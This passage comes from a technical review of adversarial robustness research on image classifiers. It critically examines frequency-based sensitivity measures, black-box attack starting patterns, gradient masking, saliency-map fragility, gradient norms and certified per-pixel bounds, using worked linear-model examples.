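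The two results may be compatible, because "low frequency" refers to different waves in each. The ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues shows only waves with up to 31 cycles across the image in each direction. In an 8 by 8 block transform of a 224-pixel image, each step in u adds 14 cycles across the image, so the whole map corresponds roughly to the first three of the eight frequencies in each direction. The block test also has no close equivalent of a smooth wave with two or three cycles across the image, because independent noise in the average of each block produces a mosaic of 8-pixel squares with sharp edges. Sensitivity could therefore rise from the lowest frequencies and then fall towards the highest.

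Recent evidence gives this some support. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) computed the frequency spectrum of PGD perturbations on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. It reports that a standard ViT-B/16 relied on middle frequencies more than the two comparison models did, one of which was adversarially trained.

However, Yin and colleagues warn that a perturbation's spectrum depends on the attack that made it. Their PGD perturbations on a standard model were spread evenly across frequencies. Random plus and minus signs would also have an even spectrum, so this result is weak evidence of which frequencies the model is sensitive to.

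An attacker who can see the model's gradient doesn't need these noise tests. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that applying a Fourier or cosine transform to the pixel gradient gives the gradient with respect to each frequency. The total size of that gradient within a band shows how much a small, well-chosen change in that band can raise the loss.

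The most sensitive frequencies have been found to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. Band variance can reflect only the dataset, because it ranks an image's frequencies the same way for every model. A sensitivity profile measured on the model itself can be a better predictor. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that noise of equal pixel error lowered accuracy most at the frequencies where the model's contrast sensitivity peaked.

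### Random noise and worst-case changes

An attacker chooses a perturbation, whereas Liu and colleagues' test adds random noise, whose first-order effects on the loss cancel on average. For small noise of variance σ² on each coefficient of band q, the average rise in the loss is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma^2 \sum_{k \in q} \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial c_k^2}$$

where the c_k are the band's coefficients. This depends on how the loss curves. The best small attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient within the band. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the first-order effect cancels, but still treat the average loss as a stand-in for the size of the gradient.

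The substitution works in a linear model with two classes. The sum of second derivatives is then p(1 − p) times the squared length of the band's weights, where p is the probability of the correct class, so both measures rank the bands in the same order. A deep network can curve in other ways, so the two rankings may differ. Even in a linear model, random noise in a band of 784 coefficients typically shifts the score by only about 1/28 as much as the best perturbation of the same ℓ2 norm, so a band where noise has little effect can still be easy to attack.

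In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) used DeepFool to search for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes a model's answer using only a small group of neighbouring frequencies. Each frequency corresponded to a cosine pattern covering the whole image rather than a separate block.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, low-frequency attacks needed much smaller changes than high-frequency ones, as band variance would predict. On CIFAR-10, the size of the required change was fairly uniform across frequencies, even though Yin and colleagues' spectrum of CIFAR-10 images is also concentrated at low frequencies. Variance would therefore have been a poor predictor there.

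Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also intervened on the data, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves. They swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and trained new networks on the results. For MNIST and ImageNet, the sensitive directions largely moved to the high frequencies, so the architecture alone did not cause the original pattern.

But the swap moves class information along with the variance. The cosine patterns are close to the principal components of natural images, and a linear classifier's weight on such a component depends on both its variance and how much the classes differ along it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to features that distinguish the classes. Their synthetic test doesn't separate the two explanations either, because the only informative direction among the 100 also had the highest variance.

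Another experiment removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a 16 by 16 square of the 32 by 32 frequency coefficients. Training on these images made the network much less sensitive to the missing frequencies. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found the opposite with circles, where networks grew more vulnerable as the data gained directions without any variance. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the CIFAR-10 result rules out a general rule that directions with little variance are easy to attack.

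### Starting directions drawn from band variance

Liu and colleagues' second piece of evidence is a practical one. For each image, they drew random coefficients with the band variances of that image, converted them to pixels, and kept only the signs. This gives a pattern in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. They then measured how strong the pattern had to be before a ResNet-50 changed its answer, and compared it with other starting patterns:

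| Starting pattern | Mean ℓ∞ distance | Median ℓ∞ distance | Mean ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.363 | 0.341 | 49.4 |
| Runs of values with alternating signs | 0.108 | 0.072 | 39.3 |
| Signs from randomly coloured squares | 0.091 | 0.083 | 35.1 |
| Signs from band-variance noise | 0.078 | 0.069 | 28.9 |

The coloured squares, which don't use variance, achieve about 95 per cent of the drop from 0.363 to 0.078, so the drop is not strong evidence for band variance. Most of the gain under ℓ∞ probably comes from moving neighbouring pixels together, or from how the patterns use the perturbation budget.

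The Gaussian pattern seems to have kept its uneven values, so it used less of the ℓ∞ budget than a sign pattern, which makes every change as large as the norm allows. Its ℓ2 norm of 49.4 over 150,528 values means a typical change of 0.127, about a third of the largest one. The Gaussian pattern needed 4.7 times the distance of the band-variance pattern under ℓ∞, but 1.7 times under ℓ2. Random signs without frequency weighting would have been a fairer control.

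Liu and colleagues' explanation also fits ResNet-50 poorly. Band variance did not correlate with brightness sensitivity on that model, so a match between the two can't easily explain why the pattern worked well on it.

Building the pattern from the target model's single most sensitive band raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 by 8.5 points with 50 queries and by 5 points with 500. On a vision transformer, however, using the band chosen for another model lowered success by 21 points. Band variance seems to be a reasonable compromise for an attacker who doesn't know the model, though it isn't the best ranking for a particular model.

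### The alignment theorem

Liu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why their pattern should resemble the sign of the gradient. Let d be the pattern of signs and n the number of colour values. The theorem gives conditions under which

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle d,\ \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\rangle\big] \ \ge\ \gamma - \varepsilon_{\text{sur}} \ >\ 0, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin \rho_i$$

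The left side is 1 if every sign agrees with the gradient's and 0 if half do. The proof replaces the true gradient with a Gaussian stand-in, whose variance in each band comes from the noise test. ρᵢ is the correlation at colour value i between this stand-in and the random pattern before the signs are taken. The arcsine converts this correlation into agreement between signs. For example, two such Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.5 have the same sign two thirds of the time, which gives a value of 1/3. The term ε_sur allows for the mismatch between the stand-in and the true gradient.

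The theorem requires γ to be positive and ε_sur to be smaller than γ. For the first condition, Liu and colleagues assume that the pattern's coefficients correlate positively with those of the stand-in, on average across the bands. Equal variances don't imply such a correlation. For example, two people's fair coin tosses have the same variance but are uncorrelated.

The sampling procedure rules out the correlation because it draws the noise independently of the gradient, and for any given image a pattern and its exact opposite are equally likely. If one matches 51 per cent of the gradient's signs, the other matches 49 per cent, so the expected alignment is zero. Liu and colleagues use this symmetry to show that ordinary random noise has zero expected alignment. They also report that the band-variance pattern had the highest measured similarity to the gradient's sign, but an independent, symmetric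 draw can produce a positive average only by chance or through selection among patterns.

Matching the variances can still help by making large shifts more likely. Before the signs are taken, the variance of a linear model's shift is the sum over bands of the noise variance times the squared gradient length. Suppose two bands have squared gradient lengths of 9 and 1. Noise variances of 1 and 1 give a typical shift of √10, or 3.2. Variances of 1.8 and 0.2, with the same total, give √16.4, or 4.0. Half of these shifts go the wrong way, but an attacker can try the opposite pattern.

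Liu and colleagues also conclude that better alignment brings the pattern closer to the decision boundary. This assumes that the boundary is locally linear, in which case the distance to it along a pattern is the shortest distance, R, divided by the pattern's cosine similarity to the gradient. Even then, a higher average similarity need not mean a shorter average distance. Two patterns with similarities of 0.01 and 0.03 have an average distance of about 67R, while two patterns with similarities of 0.02 have an average distance of 50R, although the average similarity is the same.

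### Frequency and position

An attacker could not use a ranking of frequencies, even a perfect one, to choose which pixels to change. Each of the 64 patterns in a block has a non-zero value at every pixel, so every coefficient depends on every pixel in the block, and changing one coefficient changes the whole block.

Band sensitivity also doesn't show which block to change. Suppose one model's gradient is nonzero only in the top left block of an image, while another model has the same gradient values only in the bottom right block. Both models have the same total gradient in every band, but an attacker should change opposite corners. Converting band variances back into a pixel map doesn't recover the position either, because it gives one 8 by 8 pattern of expected noise, repeated in all 784 blocks.

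A Fourier transform of the whole image records position mainly in the phase of each wave, meaning how far the wave is shifted. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Same Answer, Different Representations* that the magnitude gives the amount of each frequency and the phase gives its location. Band variance and the usual sensitivity profiles discard the phase.

An experiment by Yin and colleagues shows that fog's effect on a model depends on more than its strength at each frequency. They trained a model on images with added noise that matched simulated fog in average strength at each frequency. Its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for a model trained without the noise.

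To choose places as well as frequencies, an attacker would have to keep the blocks separate and score each coefficient within each block. The transformed gradient provides those scores if the attacker has access to the model. An attacker without access can use the size of the image's own coefficients, but summing their squares within a block gives local variance again, and its link with sensitivity is uncertain.

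## From a map of sensitive pixels to a judgement of the model

Even a perfect ranking of an image's pixels by sensitivity doesn't show how large a perturbation the model can withstand on that image, let alone how vulnerable the model is in general. Ranking pixels, ranking images and ranking models are separate problems that need different information.

### Weak pixels, weak images and weak models

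Suppose two linear models, A and B, both have the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. They differ only in the constant added to the score, which makes B's score 1.8 lower than A's on every image. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the two models have identical saliency maps.

Image 1 belongs to the class with positive scores. It scores 2 on model A and 0.2 on model B. Image 2 belongs to the class with negative scores, and it scores −0.2 on A and −2 on B. The smallest sufficient ℓ∞ budget is the margin divided by the sum of the weights, which is 8:

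| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Image 2 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

In all four cases the map correctly ranks the first input as the most sensitive. But an attack on image 1 needs ten times the budget against A that it needs against B, which the map doesn't show. The order reverses on image 2, so image 1 alone isn't enough to tell which model is weaker. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can make each model misclassify one of the two images. Comparing the models requires attacking many images, and the result depends on how common each kind of image is.

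Some maps also leave out the size of the gradient. If the scores in a map are rescaled to add up to 1, a model with weights 8, 4, 2 and 2 has the same map as A and B, but at an equal margin it can withstand a perturbation only half as large.

The word "model" is also ambiguous, because it can mean one trained network or every network trained in the same way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and ran the resulting images through four more networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. At small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations barely changed the other networks' outputs. The researchers call these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. At larger budgets, most successful perturbations altered features that the other networks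 had also learned. A weak point found with a small budget may therefore be absent from a retrained copy of the same network.

### Gradient masking

A model can have a gradient of almost zero at an image and still be easy to attack. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a model has one input x, and its margin is 1 when x is below 0.51 and −1 otherwise. At x = 0.5 the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map is blank. FGSM leaves the input unchanged, and so does PGD if it starts there. Yet raising x by 0.01, about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, changes the prediction.

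Random starting points help in this example because about a third of those within a budget of 8/255 already lie past the step. They stop helping when the step depends on many pixels. For the average of 1,000 pixels, independent random changes within the same budget typically move the average by only 0.0006, and practically never by 0.01. An attacker who knows how the model works can instead replace the step with a smooth slope when computing the gradient. The gradient at 0.5 then points towards the boundary, and following it fools the original model.

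Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways in which this happens:

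- The defence includes an operation with no usable derivative, or one that is numerically unstable.
- The defence randomises the network or the input, so the gradient is random too.
- The defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output, and the gradient vanishes or explodes along the way.

Athalye and colleagues developed attacks that overcome each kind of obfuscated gradient. The defences had looked safe because earlier attacks missed existing adversarial perturbations. A blank or noisy saliency map is therefore not evidence that a model is robust.

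According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), one warning sign of masking is that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where attacks with full access fail. An attacker with more information should do at least as well. In the one-input example, trying 0.49 and 0.51 works, but following the gradient doesn't. Researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the list can't be conclusive because some cases of masking don't fit it.

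Recent studies still judge robustness by running strong attacks. *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024) uses Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that depends less on the attacker's choice of settings, along with an attack that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, because a better attack might succeed on more images.

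### Maps that change while the answer stays the same

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small perturbations that change a saliency map but not the predicted class. Their method resembles PGD, except that each step increases the change in the map instead of increasing the loss. One version lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and another moves the map's centre of mass. A third concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chooses. In a photograph of a lorry, it moved the focus of the map to a cloud above the lorry.

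They tested 512 ImageNet images on SqueezeNet. The attacks changed the maps drastically without changing the predicted class or greatly affecting the model's confidence. Even random noise disturbed the maps. When every pixel was randomly shifted up or down by 8 brightness steps, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

Two unrelated rankings would share only about 2 per cent, so the clean map was still partly useful. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. A map of the clean image might therefore still identify a sensitive region after its ranking of individual pixels is no longer accurate.

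They stress that each map correctly describes the gradient at its own image. The gradient changes because the network is not linear. As a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the gradient by Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so no perturbation can alter the map.

Ghorbani and colleagues give g(w·x), a curved function of a weighted sum, as the simplest model with a fragile map. However, its gradient is always a multiple of w, so a perturbation scales every pixel's score by the same factor. The ranking and the rescaled map stay the same, and a perturbation can reorder the pixels only in a more complicated model.

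A stable map doesn't imply a robust model. The maps of models A and B never change, yet B misclassifies image 1 when the image is altered by just over 0.025. It is less clear whether a robust model can have a fragile map, because SqueezeNet was not trained to resist attacks. But Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

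### Sparse maps after adversarial training

Adversarial training tends to produce sparse saliency maps, in which a few pixels have large scores and the rest are close to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains this for networks with one hidden layer. The paper studies a method closely related to adversarial training. This method adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how far the output can move within the perturbation budget.

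Their theorem lets the amount of data and the number of neurons grow while the budget shrinks to zero at a suitable rate. The trained networks then approach a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1 \, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal{B}}$$

The integral is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient over the data distribution μ. The other term measures the network's complexity through the size of its weights, and α sets the balance between the two. The ℓ1 norm appears because it determines how much an ℓ∞ attack can shift the output. Minimising it favours sparse gradients, as a comparison of three linear models with a margin of 1 shows:

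| Weights | ℓ∞ budget needed | ℓ2 budget needed | Change needed at the best single input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model with weights 2, 0, 0 and 0 is safer than the evenly weighted one under ℓ∞, equally safe under ℓ2, and easier to fool by changing one input. The model with weights 4, 0, 0 and 0 has an equally sparse map but is no safer than the evenly weighted model under any of these three kinds of perturbation. A model with a sparser map can therefore be more or less safe, depending on the norm and the size of the gradient.

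Lunk and colleagues tested the effect with ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, using five random seeds, and with existing ResNet-50 models on ImageNet. Adversarial training reduced the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. That share is a poor measure of sparsity by itself, because halving every entry also raises it. They therefore also report Hoyer sparsity, which for a gradient g with n entries is

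$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

This measure ignores the gradient's size. It equals 1 for the weights (2, 0, 0, 0) and 0 for the weights (1, 1, 1, 1). It also rose with the training budget, so the maps did become sparser in shape. The theorem describes what happens as the budget shrinks to zero, so it doesn't fully explain this trend.

Adversarial training with ℓ2 perturbations did not increase Hoyer sparsity. That training is also meant to make a network more robust, so greater robustness probably doesn't require a sparser map. Earlier results support this. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient stayed nearly proportional across training methods, including ℓ∞ adversarial training. Hoyer sparsity depends on the ratio of those norms, so it can't have changed much in those networks,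 although their vulnerability varied greatly. This is hard to reconcile with the rise in sparsity that Lunk and colleagues found, unless the architecture or the range of training budgets explains the difference.

Sparsity may be a useful indicator of robustness when comparing networks that differ only in their ℓ∞ training budget. It is a poor indicator for an unfamiliar model, because a defence that masks its gradient could have nearly every entry below the threshold and still be easy to attack.

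### The average gradient norm

The size of the loss gradient is more informative about a whole model than its pattern across pixels. As in a linear model, the most that a small perturbation can raise the loss is about ε times the gradient's norm, using the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ budget and the ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 budget. Shuffling the gradient's entries among the pixels doesn't change this norm, so the norm can't show where to attack. A rescaled saliency map shows only where to attack, because rescaling removes the norm.

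*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* reports a one-to-one relationship between average gradient norm and vulnerability in convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training at various strengths. The PGD attacks changed pixels by at most 0.5 per cent of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255. Networks from all the training methods lay close to a single curve. This is strong evidence that a simple statistic can rank models, at least within one architecture and at a small attack budget. The first-order approximation should become less accurate at 8/255.

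Another experiment enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. Without strong regularisation, the average gradient norm and the vulnerability both rose with the side length, while accuracy stayed about the same. The gradient norm therefore distinguished networks that had similar accuracy.

The norm has to be measured on images the network has not trained on. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so measuring the norm on training images would have made the network seem to be getting safer.

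Rescaling a network's logits can also make the norm of the loss gradient misleading. Suppose a two-class model classifies an image correctly, with a gap of 2 between its logits. Multiplying both logits by 10 on every input leaves all classifications unchanged, so the same perturbations still fool the model. But the loss gradient at this image shrinks by a factor of nearly six million, because the model now gives the wrong class almost no probability. On an image that the model gets wrong by the same margin, the loss gradient grows about elevenfold. Dividing the margin by the norm of its own gradient avoids this problem, because both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same.

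### Kernel norms

Coppola and Lee found a statistic that can be computed without images or gradients. They studied the first layer of three convolutional networks, where each channel applies one small grid of weights, its kernel, across the whole image. For each test image, they computed the layer's output on the clean version and on an adversarial version, replaced some clean channels with their adversarial counterparts, and ran the rest of the network on the mixture.

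In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the three most damaging of the 16 channels lowered accuracy by 98 per cent under Auto-PGD at 8/255. Most other sets of three had little effect. The most vulnerable channels tended to have kernels with a large ℓ2 norm. Coppola and Lee suggest that larger weights amplify the adversarial change more. Doubling every weight in a kernel doubles the change in its output, but many networks then divide each channel by its typical spread, which would cancel the doubling. A large kernel norm may therefore correlate with vulnerability without causing it.

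The correlation is also less certain than it looks in the plots. Each channel appears up to 15 times, once for each number of channels replaced together, and its rank is nearly the same each time. The ResNet-20 result therefore rests on 16 separate channels. None of the networks was adversarially trained, and Coppola and Lee say that experiments on more datasets and models are necessary.

With two other attacks, the ranking of channel combinations by their effect on the logits was nearly the same, but accuracy collapsed only when almost all the channels came from the adversarial image. The kernel norm may therefore help predict which channels carry an attack's effect, but not how strong the effect will be. Because a kernel applies the same weights at every position, its norm can't show which pixels to change. It also doesn't rank images. Coppola and Lee did not test whether networks with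 larger kernels are more vulnerable overall.

### Fisher-information maps for medical classifiers

Sengupta and Anastasio (2026), in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, measure how much a small change to an image alters all the class probabilities together. They build a matrix from the gradient of each class's log-probability:

$$F(x) = \sum_c p_c\, g_c g_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c = \nabla_x \log p_c$$

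A small perturbation δ changes the probabilities by about ½δᵀFδ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The output is most sensitive along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues. Sengupta and Anastasio project the image onto these eigenvectors to get a map.

With two classes, the matrix reduces to

$$F(x) = p_1 p_2\, \nabla s\, \nabla s^{\top}$$

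where s is the difference between the two logits. The only sensitive direction is then the gradient of s, and the projection is that gradient multiplied by a single number. The Fisher map therefore ranks pixels in exactly the same order as the size of the logit-difference gradient. It can give a different ranking only when there are three or more classes.

The matrix does add some information about the image as a whole. The factor p₁p₂ is 0.25 when the model is undecided and 0.0099 when it gives one class 99 per cent, so for the same gradient, the measured sensitivity is about 25 times as high when the model is undecided. This could help rank images by vulnerability, but Sengupta and Anastasio didn't test whether it does.

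They tested the maps on retinal scans, chest X-rays and simulated brain MRI images. They replaced the highest-ranked 1 to 3 per cent of pixels with random noise, and compared the loss of performance with the loss from replacing "insensitive" pixels. The difference was larger for the Fisher maps than for six other explanation methods, but those six did not include the plain gradient, and there was no random control.

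The choice of insensitive pixels may also have favoured the Fisher maps. The insensitive pixels are those with the smallest values after subtracting the projection from the image. The projection is usually a tiny part of the image, so if black has the value 0, most of these pixels are dark. Noise in the dark background of an X-ray may do little harm whatever map one uses.

Each map is valid only for inputs very close to the image it was computed on. On the retinal scans and X-rays, maps computed after an FGSM attack had almost no correlation with the maps of the clean images. The maps also differed between architectures. VGG16 and ResNet-18 performed about equally well on X-rays, but the sensitive pixels of VGG16 lay nearer the borders of the heart, while those of ResNet-18 were more spread out. This difference is another reason to be cautious about rankings taken from a surrogate model.

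### A guaranteed range for each pixel

Certification does not depend on any particular attack, because it proves that no perturbation within a given region changes the model's answer. Most certificates allow every pixel to change by up to the same amount. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) instead gives each pixel j its own range ε_j. The answer stays the same even if all the pixels change within their ranges at once.

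Many sets of ranges can satisfy this condition, so they look for the one with the largest product, which is the volume of the safe region. In a linear model with n inputs and margin m, the solution is

$$\varepsilon_j = \frac{m}{n\,|w_j|}$$

For model A and image 1, the ranges are 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5. For model B they are ten times smaller, so the certified ranges distinguish the two models, unlike the saliency map. Each range allows for the other pixels moving too, so it can be smaller than the distance a pixel could safely move by itself. For example, the first input of model A has a certified range of 0.125, but it could move by almost 0.5 if the others stayed fixed.

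In a deep network, the method calculates lower and upper limits for every neuron, layer by layer, replacing each curved activation function with two straight lines that enclose it. The ranges are safe if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest of every other class. An optimiser then enlarges the ranges as far as it can, and a last step shrinks them until the guarantee holds.

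The next table gives average results for networks with three hidden layers. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the ranges need halving to compare them with budgets on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Training | One range for all pixels | Separate ranges, geometric mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 300 neurons per layer | Ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
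| MNIST, 300 neurons per layer | Adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

In a linear model, the ratio in the last column equals the arithmetic mean of the weights' magnitudes divided by their geometric mean. The ratio is 1 when all the weights have the same magnitude and rises as they become more unequal. The higher ratios after adversarial training therefore suggest that sensitivity varied more between pixels, which would make a good ranking more valuable to an attacker.

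Liu and colleagues also report that the ranges have nearly the same pattern on different MNIST images, which would mean that some pixels are consistently safer than others. The average cosine similarity between two images' ranges was 0.977 for an ordinary network and 0.996 for an adversarially trained one. The ordinary network's score is weak evidence, because any two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity if their entries vary little. Two unrelated lists whose entries vary by about 15 per cent around their mean would also score about 0.977. The adversarially trained network's score is better evidence of a shared pattern, because its ranges were much more uneven. MNIST digits are centred on a blank background, so the pattern may not hold for photographs.

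A successful attack shows that the smallest sufficient uniform ℓ∞ budget is no larger than the one it used, while a valid certificate shows that it is larger than the one certified. Gradient masking can make an attack fail, but it can't make a valid certificate cover too large a budget. In the one-input example, no valid certificate could cover an increase of 0.01.

A small certified range may mean that a pixel is sensitive, or only that the calculation was too cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their limits become looser in deeper networks and for larger ranges. Even the adversarially trained SVHN network had an average uniform guarantee of only about 0.7/255. The method also repeats the layer-by-layer calculation at every optimisation step, and Liu and colleagues describe its complexity as an issue. They tested it only on small images, and it would be far harder to apply to the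 large models where a quick statistic would be most useful.
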